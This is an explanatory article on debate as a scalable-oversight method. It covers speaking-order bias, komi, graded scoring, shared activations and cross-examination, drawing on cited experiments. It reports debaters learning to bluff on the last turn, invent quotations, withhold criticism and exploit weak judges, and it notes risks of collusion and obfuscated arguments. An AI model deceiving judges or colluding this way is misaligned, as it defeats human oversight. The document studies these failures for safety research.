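# Debate variants for AI alignment: unequal roles and additional agents

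## The debate game and the ways it can be uneven

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check by themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. The judge decides who won, and that verdict is the reward used to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, which UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, defines as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system's behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

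### Why people need help judging

Developers train much of an AI system's behaviour by having people compare outputs and teaching the system to produce the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and the robot can imitate the movement. A person may be unable to steer a simulated robot through a backflip but can still see whether it did one. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could look for flaws, but its objections may also be wrong in ways the person misses, so they need to be criticised too. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point the person can judge.

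People already cannot check some outputs themselves. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of code, far too much for anyone to read. A computer could check it because the code was in Lean, a formal language for proofs. Few tasks come in a form that a computer can check this way, and even in mathematics some human judgment is still needed. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the accompanying paper.

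In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a more ordinary case, in which an AI agent carries out a social science research project. The agent makes many choices not specified in its instructions. It might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. No automatic test covers every such choice, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly.

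### How the game works

The 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly what the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

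The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing." Developers need the full debate only during training. Afterwards, they can stop at the second step and take the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. The judge cannot tell from this answer alone whether a better destination exists. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and he seems to be winning. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't stop just because the judge feels certain, since the judge might have felt sure that Bali was the better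 answer when Bob proposed it, then sure that it wasn't after hearing about the passport.

Much of what one could say about the vacation never comes up, such as Bali's beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule would seem strange to people who talk to learn from each other, and it makes sense only if both debaters already bring the best available arguments.

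The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep an invented story consistent with whatever the opponent brings up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question and ran one small test on images of handwritten digits. Their judge, an image classifier, named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, so this liar had far less freedom than one who argues in words.

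Debaters are trained by self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides, so each improvement in one debater gives the other a harder opponent. Programs for Go and chess reached superhuman strength this way. Researchers hope that training settles near an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. If lies are easier to refute than to tell, a liar would gain by switching to the truth, so lying would not be part of an equilibrium.

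Even when a winning honest strategy exists, training may not find it or keep to it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so whichever of them starts lying again wins. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters who do not know in advance how the judge will rule. They construct cases where two opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. They also prove that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many times as many wrong answers.

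Theorists want a debate protocol to give two guarantees about a contest between a defender, who must uphold a claim, and a challenger, who attacks it. Completeness means that when the claim is true, an honest defender can win whatever the challenger does. Soundness means that when the claim is false, a dishonest defender cannot win against an honest challenger. A useful protocol needs both, since a judge who rejected everything would give perfect soundness and no completeness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows for judges whose answers vary by chance. It requires the judge to accept true claims with a probability above one half and false claims with a probability below it. In the strongest kind of guarantee, one honest strategy works against every opponent. In a weaker kind, each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, but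 that reply may differ from one opponent to the next. Li and colleagues argue that the first kind is much easier to find through training.

### Why taking turns extends the judge's reach

Suppose the judge is a fast procedure H that reads a question q and whatever the debaters say, then returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. With no debaters, H can answer only the questions it can work out alone. Adding one debater helps because H can check some answers it couldn't find itself. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check them is easy. With one debater, the answer to q is yes if there is a statement x that the judge accepts, written ∃x H(q, x) = 1.

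With two debaters the formula becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, there is an x such that for every y the judge accepts. Alice picks x to make the judge say yes, and Bob picks y to make the judge say no. In the vacation example x is Alice's destination, y is Bob's rival destination, and the judge only has to be able to compare two places. A judge working alone would have to compare Alaska with every other place on the map before calling it the best. Bob wants to win, so he looks through the map himself and brings back the strongest rival, and the judge makes a single comparison. The catch is that this works only if Bob searches well. A rival that he overlooks is one the judge never hears about.

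Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues show how the extra turns help, using the task of counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which together determine the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must also be false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points to one of the parts, and they repeat this until a single number remains, which the judge tests. The number of splits is only about the number of binary digits in the largest number, even though the range may hold exponentially many numbers. In this method, which researchers call recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into subclaims and continue on one of them until the judge can check it.

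A polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take, if the debaters play optimally and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. With a single debater, the same judge can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits for a question of length n, because one debater can write out the whole checking procedure and the other can point to a single wrong step. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observed in 2023 that the honest side may have to simulate exponentially many steps, which no real system can do. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem only as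 an analogy. Lechner and colleagues doubt that it is the right one, since an AI system's advantage over people probably lies more in what it has learned about the world than in solving the hardest cases of such problems.

### Consultancy, the one-sided baseline

To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer with no opponent while the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, assigned the consultant the correct answer half of the time. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describe consultancy as a simplified version of ordinary training on human feedback, in which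 the judge gets no help from criticism or competing claims. They also used double consultancy, which shows the judge a one-sided case for each answer. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from the debaters' replies to each other.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Training on a judge's approval will make models more persuasive with or without an opponent, so this finding is perhaps the best practical argument for having one.

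The benefit depends on who is judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though not by a statistically significant amount.

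### Four kinds of unevenness

The argument for debate depends on the two debaters being roughly equal in strength. Self-play makes them equal in one sense, because both sides run the same model, but they can still differ in when they speak, what role they have, how much work that role takes and what they know.

Speaking order matters because nobody can answer the last statement, so the last speaker can risk a bolder falsehood. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models take turns debating subjective questions before a weaker AI judge. In every pairing but one, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance. Going first can also help if the opening statement frames the issue. In both cases, the verdict depends partly on speaking order, and training then reinforces whatever the favored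 debater said.

One debater's job can be harder than the other's even when both get the same number of turns. Kovařík and Carey (2019) call some questions unfair for this reason in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* Suppose the claim is that all of K facts hold, and each turn reveals one fact. An honest defender has to reveal all K, while the liar only has to avoid revealing any of them. If the turns run out first, the honest side fails to prove a true claim. The unfairness comes more from how the work is divided than from the question. If the defender can assert all K facts at once and the challenger must name one that fails, the judge only has to check that one.

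The most obvious danger is that a more capable debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Giving both sides the same model removes the difference in ability, but one side's task may still require far more computation than the other's. With little computation, a dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument, one known to contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. The honest debater then loses despite being just as capable and knowing that something is wrong.

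Debaters may also know different things. Debate is used because both debaters are supposed to know more than the judge, but it can fail when only one of them has seen a relevant fact, because a false statement about it can then go unchallenged. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin that nobody ever reveals, where debating heads or tails is useless. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) quantifies the effect of gaps between debaters in a formal model. When the two sides cannot see each other's available moves, the guaranteed limit on the judge's error is weaker than when they can, and a worked example proves that no rule for picking the winner achieves a better rate in general.

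Some variants of debate try to remove unevenness by changing the order of speaking or the scoring, or by giving each debater access to the other's thinking. Other variants make the roles unequal on purpose. For example, a proposer may write a solution that a critic only assesses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which a prover splits a claim into parts and an estimator only gives each part a probability. A third group of variants adds agents, either as further participants or as a new pair at every step. Adding agents increases the risk of collusion, in which debaters who should oppose each other cooperate to mislead the judge.

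## Evening out speaking order and scoring

Suppose Alice and Bob each get two statements in the vacation debate, and Bob speaks last. He is losing, so he uses his final statement to claim that no flights will leave for Alaska until spring. Alice knows this is false and could show it in a sentence, but she has no turn left, so Bob wins. He would have lost if he had made the claim one turn earlier, and he learns from winning to save his boldest lies for his last statement.

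The advantage can also go to whoever moves first, as in Go. Irving and colleagues note that developers could at least measure such an advantage. Two copies of one model should each win about half of their debates against each other, so if the copy that opens wins clearly more or less than half, the speaking order is responsible.

### The digit game

In the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, an honest player and a liar take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection. The experiment shows an order effect clearly because rhetoric cannot sway its judge. The researchers first trained the judge to name digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, then left it unchanged. The debaters, which had no training, could reveal only non-black pixels, four or six in total. Each chose its moves with a search that tried 10,000 continuations per move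 and could consult the judge, so the results approximate what very strong players would achieve.

The game has two versions. With precommitment, the liar has to name a false digit before the first pixel appears. The winner is then the debater whose digit the judge rates as more likely, and the other eight digits don't count. Without precommitment, the liar wins if the judge's best guess is any wrong digit at all. The honest player won the following shares of games:

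| Pixels | Who moves first | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

The honest player did better moving second in every case. An argument called strategy stealing explains why. Suppose a player has a plan that wins when they move first. The plan's second move may depend on the opponent's first move, its third on the opponent's first two, and so on. A player who moves second has always seen one more opposing move than the plan requires. They can ignore the extra move and follow the plan, which still wins because the judge sees only the final set of pixels, not the order in which they appeared. The one complication is that the opponent may have just revealed the pixel the plan would reveal next. Moving second is therefore at least as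 good as moving first, and better whenever the extra information helps.

This argument doesn't carry over to natural-language debates, because it assumes the judge can't tell what order the statements were made in, and a transcript shows the judge that order.

Precommitment cut the effect of speaking order from 14.1 percentage points to 3.0 with six pixels, and from 17.4 to 2.9 with four. Without it, a liar who moves last can see which of the nine wrong digits is closest to overtaking the right one, then reveal a pixel that pushes that digit ahead. An honest player who moves last can likewise reveal a pixel that counts against whichever wrong digit is leading. Once the liar has committed to a digit, moving last matters less because the final pixel only adds evidence about two known claims.

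Precommitment also made verdicts more accurate on average, which a fair order of play alone cannot do. If the players had alternated who went first in the six-pixel game without precommitment, neither would have had an advantage from order, but the honest player would have won only 74.4% of the time. With precommitment, the honest player won an average of 88.9% of the time.

The ordinary debate game already includes some precommitment, since both debaters state an answer before they argue, but they commit only to that answer. Bob is still defending Bali when he invents the missing flights, and the rules let him introduce a new fact in his last turn.

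### Simultaneous statements, swapped places and komi

Irving and colleagues suggest three ways to remove an advantage that comes from speaking order. One is to have both debaters write their statements at the same time, so that each can respond only to earlier rounds and neither sees the other's closing statement before writing their own. But the closing statements still go unanswered, so both debaters can now end with a bluff.

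Simultaneous play is also harder to learn. When players take turns and can see all earlier moves, every position has a best move. When they move at the same time, there may be no single best move, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable choice loses. Suppose Alice has room in her closing statement to guard against only one of two attacks. If she always guards against the same one, Bob will use the other, so both have to vary their choices at random. Each reward then depends partly on who guessed right, which makes it a noisier training signal.

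Another remedy is to hold two debates on the same question, with Alice opening one and Bob the other, and ask the judge who did better overall. This gives both debaters the same opportunities, but it doubles what the judge has to read and weigh, and debate is meant to save scarce human attention. Each debater also still has the last word once, so a bluff that works only in the final turn will work in both debates.

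The third remedy comes from Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points, called komi, to make up for moving second. Suppose a judge scores debaters out of 100, and when copies of one model debate each other, the last speaker averages 56 points and the first speaker 50. The right komi is then 6 points for whoever opens. If Alice opens and scores 61 to Bob's 64, komi gives her the win by 67 to 64. If she opens again and scores 52 to his 70, komi raises her score to 58 and Bob still wins, as he should, because speaking last doesn't explain an 18-point lead.

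A judge who only names the winner would have said "Bob" both times, leaving no score to add the 6 points to. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for smooth scores, but suggest that noisy verdicts could be used instead. Suppose 100 judges vote on each debate, and the last speaker gets 60 votes when both sides argue equally well. Bob then needs more than 60 votes to win, so if he gets 55, Alice wins. This works only if the judges disagree often enough. If all 100 sided with the last speaker whenever the debate was close, Bob would get 100 votes whether he had argued slightly worse, equally well or far better, and no handicap could separate these cases.

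Komi also corrects only the average advantage of speaking last. That advantage may be larger on a question with many obscure facts than on one where the judge can check most claims, and it may grow once the debaters have practised using it. Developers would have to keep measuring it throughout training.

### Win-or-lose and graded scores

Smooth scores would also help discourage debaters who are behind from taking big risks. Go players who are behind tend to start large fights, because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one and the fight might turn the game around. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to behave the same way if only winning matters. A debater who is behind could, for example, make a misleading claim and hope it succeeds.

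One proposal is to let the judge give Alice any score a between −1 and 1, and Bob −a. The game stays zero-sum, but the size of a defeat now matters. Suppose Alice is slightly behind and has one statement left. If she replies honestly, she will certainly finish at −0.1. If she bluffs, she has a 30% chance of fooling the judge and finishing at 0.2, and a 70% chance of being caught and finishing at −0.8. Under win-or-lose scoring, any positive score counts as 1 and any negative score as −1.

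| Alice's last move | Average reward, win-or-lose | Average reward, graded |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | −1 | −0.1 |
| Bluff | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.5 |

With these numbers, a debater who cares only about winning should bluff under win-or-lose scoring, however small the chance of success, because the honest reply is sure to lose. Under graded scoring, bluffing is the better choice only if it works more than 70% of the time. Graded scoring therefore discourages lies that are unlikely to work, but not lies that the judge usually believes.

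Graded scores might also discourage some useful risks. Under win-or-lose scoring, a losing debater has a reason to look for a subtle argument that will probably fail but could win the debate, which Irving and colleagues count as a possible benefit. Whether graded scores would remove that incentive depends on how the judge treats failed arguments. If a true but unconvincing argument loses as many points as an exposed lie, debaters will avoid both.

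Graded scoring requires the judge to supply more information, and there is some evidence that people can do this. In the 2026 experiments with human judges, Carro and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer, and answers that people gave with high confidence after a debate were more reliable. Confidence in an answer isn't quite the same as a score for how well someone argued, but the result shows that such ratings can be informative.

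AI judges make this easier, because developers can run the same judge many times on the same debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. They sampled eight verdicts from a weaker judge and rewarded each role with its share of the votes. If six of the eight went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

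A vote share measures how often the judge sides with Alice, whereas the score that Irving and colleagues had in mind reflects how much better her case was. Vote share can also reward weak objections. Bob learned to pick at ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real. Most of these objections would have earned him nothing if only the majority verdict had counted, but they sometimes won him a vote or two, and so a fraction of the reward.

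### What recent experiments do

Speaking order can affect a verdict because the later speaker has heard more and because the judge may prefer whatever comes later on the page. Simultaneous turns remove the first advantage, but one statement must still appear above the other in the transcript. Many experimenters therefore use simultaneous turns and also show the judge each debate with the two sides' statements swapped. Carro and colleagues did this in 2026, as Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues had done earlier. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential turns because their own previous work had found that these favoured the second speaker.

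In that earlier work, from 2025, Carro and colleagues ran both formats with the same models and judge. When the debaters took turns, swapping the statements in the transcript would have put a rebuttal before the claim it rebutted, so the researchers had to hold each of these debates again with the other model opening.

The format changed which models seemed persuasive. OpenAI's o3 came first in both formats, but Gemini 2.0 Flash finished narrowly ahead of GPT-4o when they took turns and well behind it when they spoke simultaneously. Because the questions were subjective, the experiment could not test whether the bias made verdicts less accurate.

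Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did measure accuracy, on nine tasks that included reading comprehension, mathematics and logic. They found no significant difference between taking turns and speaking simultaneously, and concluded that the possible unfairness was unimportant. The two results can be reconciled, because an average over both speaking orders can hide a large advantage. If honest debaters won 70% of debates when they spoke first and 90% when they spoke last, the average would be 80%, and a debate with no order effect could produce the same figure. The debaters were also following prompts and had no training in this game, so they had no chance to learn how much speaking last helps.

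The same 2024 experiments tested whether it is worth showing the judge every debate in both arrangements, as Khan and colleagues had recommended. Doing so doubles the amount of judging. The judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in the other formats, but using both arrangements left their average accuracy about the same and only slightly reduced its variation. Kenton and colleagues concluded that choosing the arrangement at random is enough.

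Assigning positions at random works well for measuring average accuracy, but training is more demanding because each verdict is a reward. Although random assignment favors neither debater in the long run, a verdict decided by position alone teaches them nothing about their arguments.

How much this matters depends on the judge, and some AI judges are very sensitive to position. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The judge changed its choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. A judge choosing at random would do so in half of the pairs, so the position of an answer was influencing the choice.

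Judges also differ greatly in how strongly they favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three models on SummEval, a collection of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting answers on 908 pairs when the order of the summaries changed. It chose the later summary both times on 794 of these pairs and the earlier summary both times on only one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 conflicting pairs and chose the later summary both times on 273 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 and showed almost no overall preference. The models were comparing finished texts, not judging debates, but the results suggest that a komi fitted to one AI judge could be badly wrong for another.

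Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) balanced order and roles most thoroughly in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, which reports tournaments between debating strategies written as prompts. Each strategy argued for both the correct and the incorrect answer, and spoke both first and second in each role, so every match required four debates. For each strategy, the researchers added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge assigned to its side winning, and the strategy with the higher total won the match. This method produces a graded score without asking the judge for one, but it works only for AI judges whose probabilities the experimenters can read.

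### When the critic has the last word

None of these methods works well when one model proposes a solution and another criticises it. The critic needs a solution to criticise, so the two models cannot speak at the same time or swap places in the transcript. One of them has to speak last, and which one depends on the rules of the debate.

In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried two arrangements. In one, Alice gave a solution and Bob's critique ended the debate. In the other, Alice could reply to the critique. The reply did not help with their standard judge, but it did when they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. With the weakened judge, allowing the reply kept verdicts accurate for longer during training and made Alice's solutions correct more often.

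The transcripts suggest why. When Bob had the last word before the weak judge, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Her replies were not good examples of argument, though, because she used bold type and capital letters and made accusations against Bob. The reply also made the debate longer, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of an extra turn from the benefit of giving Alice the last one.

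With more turns, a critic can also save its best point for the end. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a post by a former competitive debater, describes this happening in training experiments on a protocol called propose-critique-decide. Lennie Wells and a colleague presented the experiments at MATS, a research training programme. The critics learned to withhold their most valuable criticism until the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer it.

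The post proposes borrowing the structure of American policy debate, a competitive format in US schools and colleges. Two speakers on the affirmative team argue for a proposition, and two on the negative team argue against it. The teams first set out their arguments in long speeches called constructives, and opponents question each speaker afterwards. Shorter speeches called rebuttals follow, in which speakers may not introduce new arguments and judges know to ignore any they do.

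The order also flips when the rebuttals begin, so the affirmative team speaks both first and last. The last word compensates the team for having the burden of proof. The flip also makes the first affirmative rebuttal very hard. In the high-school version, the speaker has five minutes to answer two opposing speeches that together last thirteen.

In AI debate, this would mean giving the proposer the last word and forbidding the critic to raise new arguments near the end. It would address the tactic that critics learned in Wells and colleagues' work, if the judge can tell a new argument from a development of an old one. A weak judge may not be able to, and both debaters would have a reason to obscure the difference.

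Two people with experience of both competitive debating and AI debate research replied to the post, and neither wanted to copy the human format. David Africa, a former champion debater, argued that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse and may weaken the benefit of self-play, so each one needs a strong justification. The training method of Kenton and colleagues shows how the benefit of self-play could weaken. It trains the model on one randomly chosen turn per problem, so each turn in a three-turn debate gets about a third of the training. Policy debate has eight speeches, not counting the questioning, so each would get about an eighth, and skill at one kind of speech may not carry over to another.

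Africa also thought that human debating teaches more about how debate fails than about how to make it work. Competitors speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it. The post had also described speakers delivering about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. Decades of refining the rules did not stop competitors from gaming the judge, and training would put AI debaters under much stronger pressure to do the same.

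Ethan Elasky, who also works on AI debate, raised a more basic objection. In policy debate, each side sets out its whole case in the constructives, whereas AI debate is meant for arguments too large to set out in full. Elasky credits the researcher Beth Barnes with observing that requiring complete opening cases would limit debate to problems in MA, the class where a judge who may use randomness can check a single written proof. Theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE. Elasky added that Barnes still thought early AI debates might look like this in practice.

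Elasky suggested some smaller changes that keep the game simple. In a free-form debate, the rules could require debaters to make each argument either in their first speech or in direct response to something new. Debaters could also write their statements simultaneously, though without the first rule both might still hold back arguments until the end. For debates that follow one branch at a time, he pointed to a 2020 idea from Barnes and Paul Christiano that lets either debater give up some reward for another round. If a win is worth 1 and an extra round reduces the reward by 0.1, Alice will request one to answer Bob's story about the flights, because she ends up with 0.9 instead of losing. Bob then has little to gain from saving the story for his last turn.

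## Giving each debater access to the other's thinking

Fair turns and scores don't help Alice if Bob is so much more capable that she can't refute his lies. Irving and colleagues rely on self-play, in which the same neural network argues both sides, to match the debaters' abilities.

Shared weights give the debaters the same knowledge and skill, but also the same mistakes. If the model wrongly believes that nobody flies to Alaska in winter, neither copy will correct the other.

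Two copies of a model may also argue unequally well because they defend different answers. Carro and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 subjective questions, each several times in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same. In debates on those questions, all four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. GPT-5 rated the arguments against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant, so better writing doesn't seem to explain the difference. If two copies of one model show the same effect, the copy arguing against their shared belief starts at a disadvantage. That helps the honest side when the belief is true and hurts it when the belief is false. The experiment can't show how often each happens, because it paired different models and its questions had no agreed answers.

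Neither copy knows what the other is thinking in a particular debate, either. Bob may know that he made up his story about the missing Alaska flights, but Alice sees only what he wrote.

### Shared activations

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 letting each debater read the other's activations from earlier turns. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes its input, the nearest thing it has to thoughts. Alice would receive Bob's statement about the flights along with the activations that produced it. The two debaters would then be more like one agent competing against itself.

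In chess, both players see the whole board but neither sees the other's plans. A player with unlimited computing power wouldn't need to see them, because they could work out the best reply to every possible plan. For the same reason, letting debaters see each other's activations doesn't change the PSPACE result. Real debaters have limited computing power, so seeing an opponent's plans saves them work and should make strong play easier to learn.

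Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from a result to calculate how a small change in each internal number would have altered it. If this calculation ran from Bob's behaviour back into Alice's activations, training could teach Alice to have thoughts that make Bob argue badly. As the proposal's one safeguard, developers would treat the shared activations as constants, which stops the calculation there. Alice could still learn to mislead Bob indirectly, because training strengthens whatever produced her winning statements, and some of that may have misled Bob by accident.

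Irving and colleagues expected that if debaters could see each other's activations, an intentional lie would be trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. If Alice can see that Bob invented the story about the flights, she knows to use her next statement to challenge it rather than to discuss the weather. But the judge can't read activations, and if Alice just calls Bob a liar, he can say the same about her. She still needs evidence the judge can check, such as a timetable.

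To discover the lie at all, Alice needs Bob's activations to contain some sign that his statement is false. Training rewards Bob for convincing the judge, so he might learn which claims about flights judges tend to accept and never work out whether those claims are true. He would then have no hidden knowledge for Alice to expose. Shared activations would also be little help against an obfuscated argument, since Bob doesn't know where its flaw is either.

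Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers a version in which debaters use transparency tools (methods for interpreting a network's internals) to look for deception in each other, and win by showing the judge the evidence. He points out that the second debater in this version has to defend an answer it thinks is less likely to be right, so the tools would have to distinguish this required pretence from dangerous deception. He also notes that debaters would need examples of deception to practise on, and producing them could mean training deceptive models, which developers are trying to avoid.

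A shared channel could also help the debaters cooperate. In a single zero-sum debate, neither gains by helping the other. But if training gave both copies some common aim, activations would let them coordinate in a form the judge can't read. Ordinary debate is vulnerable to cooperation too, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists the assumption that both debaters really oppose each other as a limitation of its experiments.

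Language models can use such channels to work together. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes a system called CIPHER in which models exchange averages of the lists of numbers that represent words. The models did 0.5–5.0% better this way than when they exchanged text. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), one model passes activations to another. Researchers often call this kind of work "debate", but the models are usually trying to reach a good answer together. In *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* (2025), for instance, two agents solve a problem separately, then revise their answers after reading each other's.

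No published work appears to have tested sharing activations between language models that argue against each other. The survey found that 99.3% of the multi-agent debate work it covered used plain text, with CIPHER the only exception.

### The ambiguity problem

Alice can also ask Bob what he is thinking, but he can choose whichever answer suits him at that point in the debate. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how this became a serious problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges at OpenAI in late 2019.

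The debates were about physics puzzles that the debaters understood and the judges found confusing. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other defended a worse one. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often avoided the question. When asked whether an iceberg's uneven density would matter, one asked what "the density varying" meant and then posed a different question. Debates did not work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

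The researchers then made the format stricter. Each side had to support its position with a few short claims, and the debate continued on one disputed point. This forced the dishonest debater to defend a particular claim, but it didn't settle what the claim meant, because nobody could define every term when a whole argument was limited to 250 characters.

A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning avoided the latest objection. The judge couldn't simply penalise vague language, because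 the honest debater had to be brief too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. It works as follows:

1. Bob makes a statement, and the system saves a copy of him at that moment.
2. The debate continues. Alice later chooses the statement and writes a question about it.
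3. The saved copy answers without seeing anything that happened after the statement.
4. Alice may ask the same question several times, each time to a fresh copy.
5. She can quote a question and its answer to the judge as part of her argument.

Suppose the traveller has $2,000, and Bob says, "A week in Bali costs $1,500, so it fits your budget." The hotel and meals do cost $1,500, but the flights cost another $1,200. Without cross-examination, Alice has to choose which part of the argument to attack. If she says, "The flights alone cost $1,200, so that price is wrong," Bob replies, "I meant the hotel and meals." The debate is now only about whether the price is right, and he wins. If she instead says, "You left out the flights, so you haven't shown that it fits the budget," he replies, "I meant everything, flights included." The debate is now only about whether a total of $1,500 fits the budget,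 and he wins again.

With cross-examination, Alice first asks the copy, "Does the $1,500 include flights?" The copy can't tell which part she will attack. She attacks the price if it answers yes and the conclusion about the budget if it answers no. If some copies say yes and others say no, she shows the judge both answers. If the copy refuses to commit and says, "That isn't a useful way to think about prices," she can quote this reply when Bob relies on the price.

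In such a simple case, Alice could have asked Bob during the debate what he meant. The method matters more when an argument contains more unclear terms than the judge has time to sort out. Alice can question copies of Bob about all of them, and the judge reads only the answers she quotes. Because she runs on the same model as Bob, she should also be able to predict how his copies will answer and plan her attack accordingly.

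In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Suppose Bob gives a false result for a computation that uses too much memory for the judge to read. Alice can ask copies of Bob for any single digit of that memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, their answers commit Bob to a full record of the computation. Some step in the record must be wrong, and Alice finds it by repeatedly halving the computation, as in the prime-counting debate. If Bob changes a digit to hide the error, Alice quotes the original answer from one of his copies.

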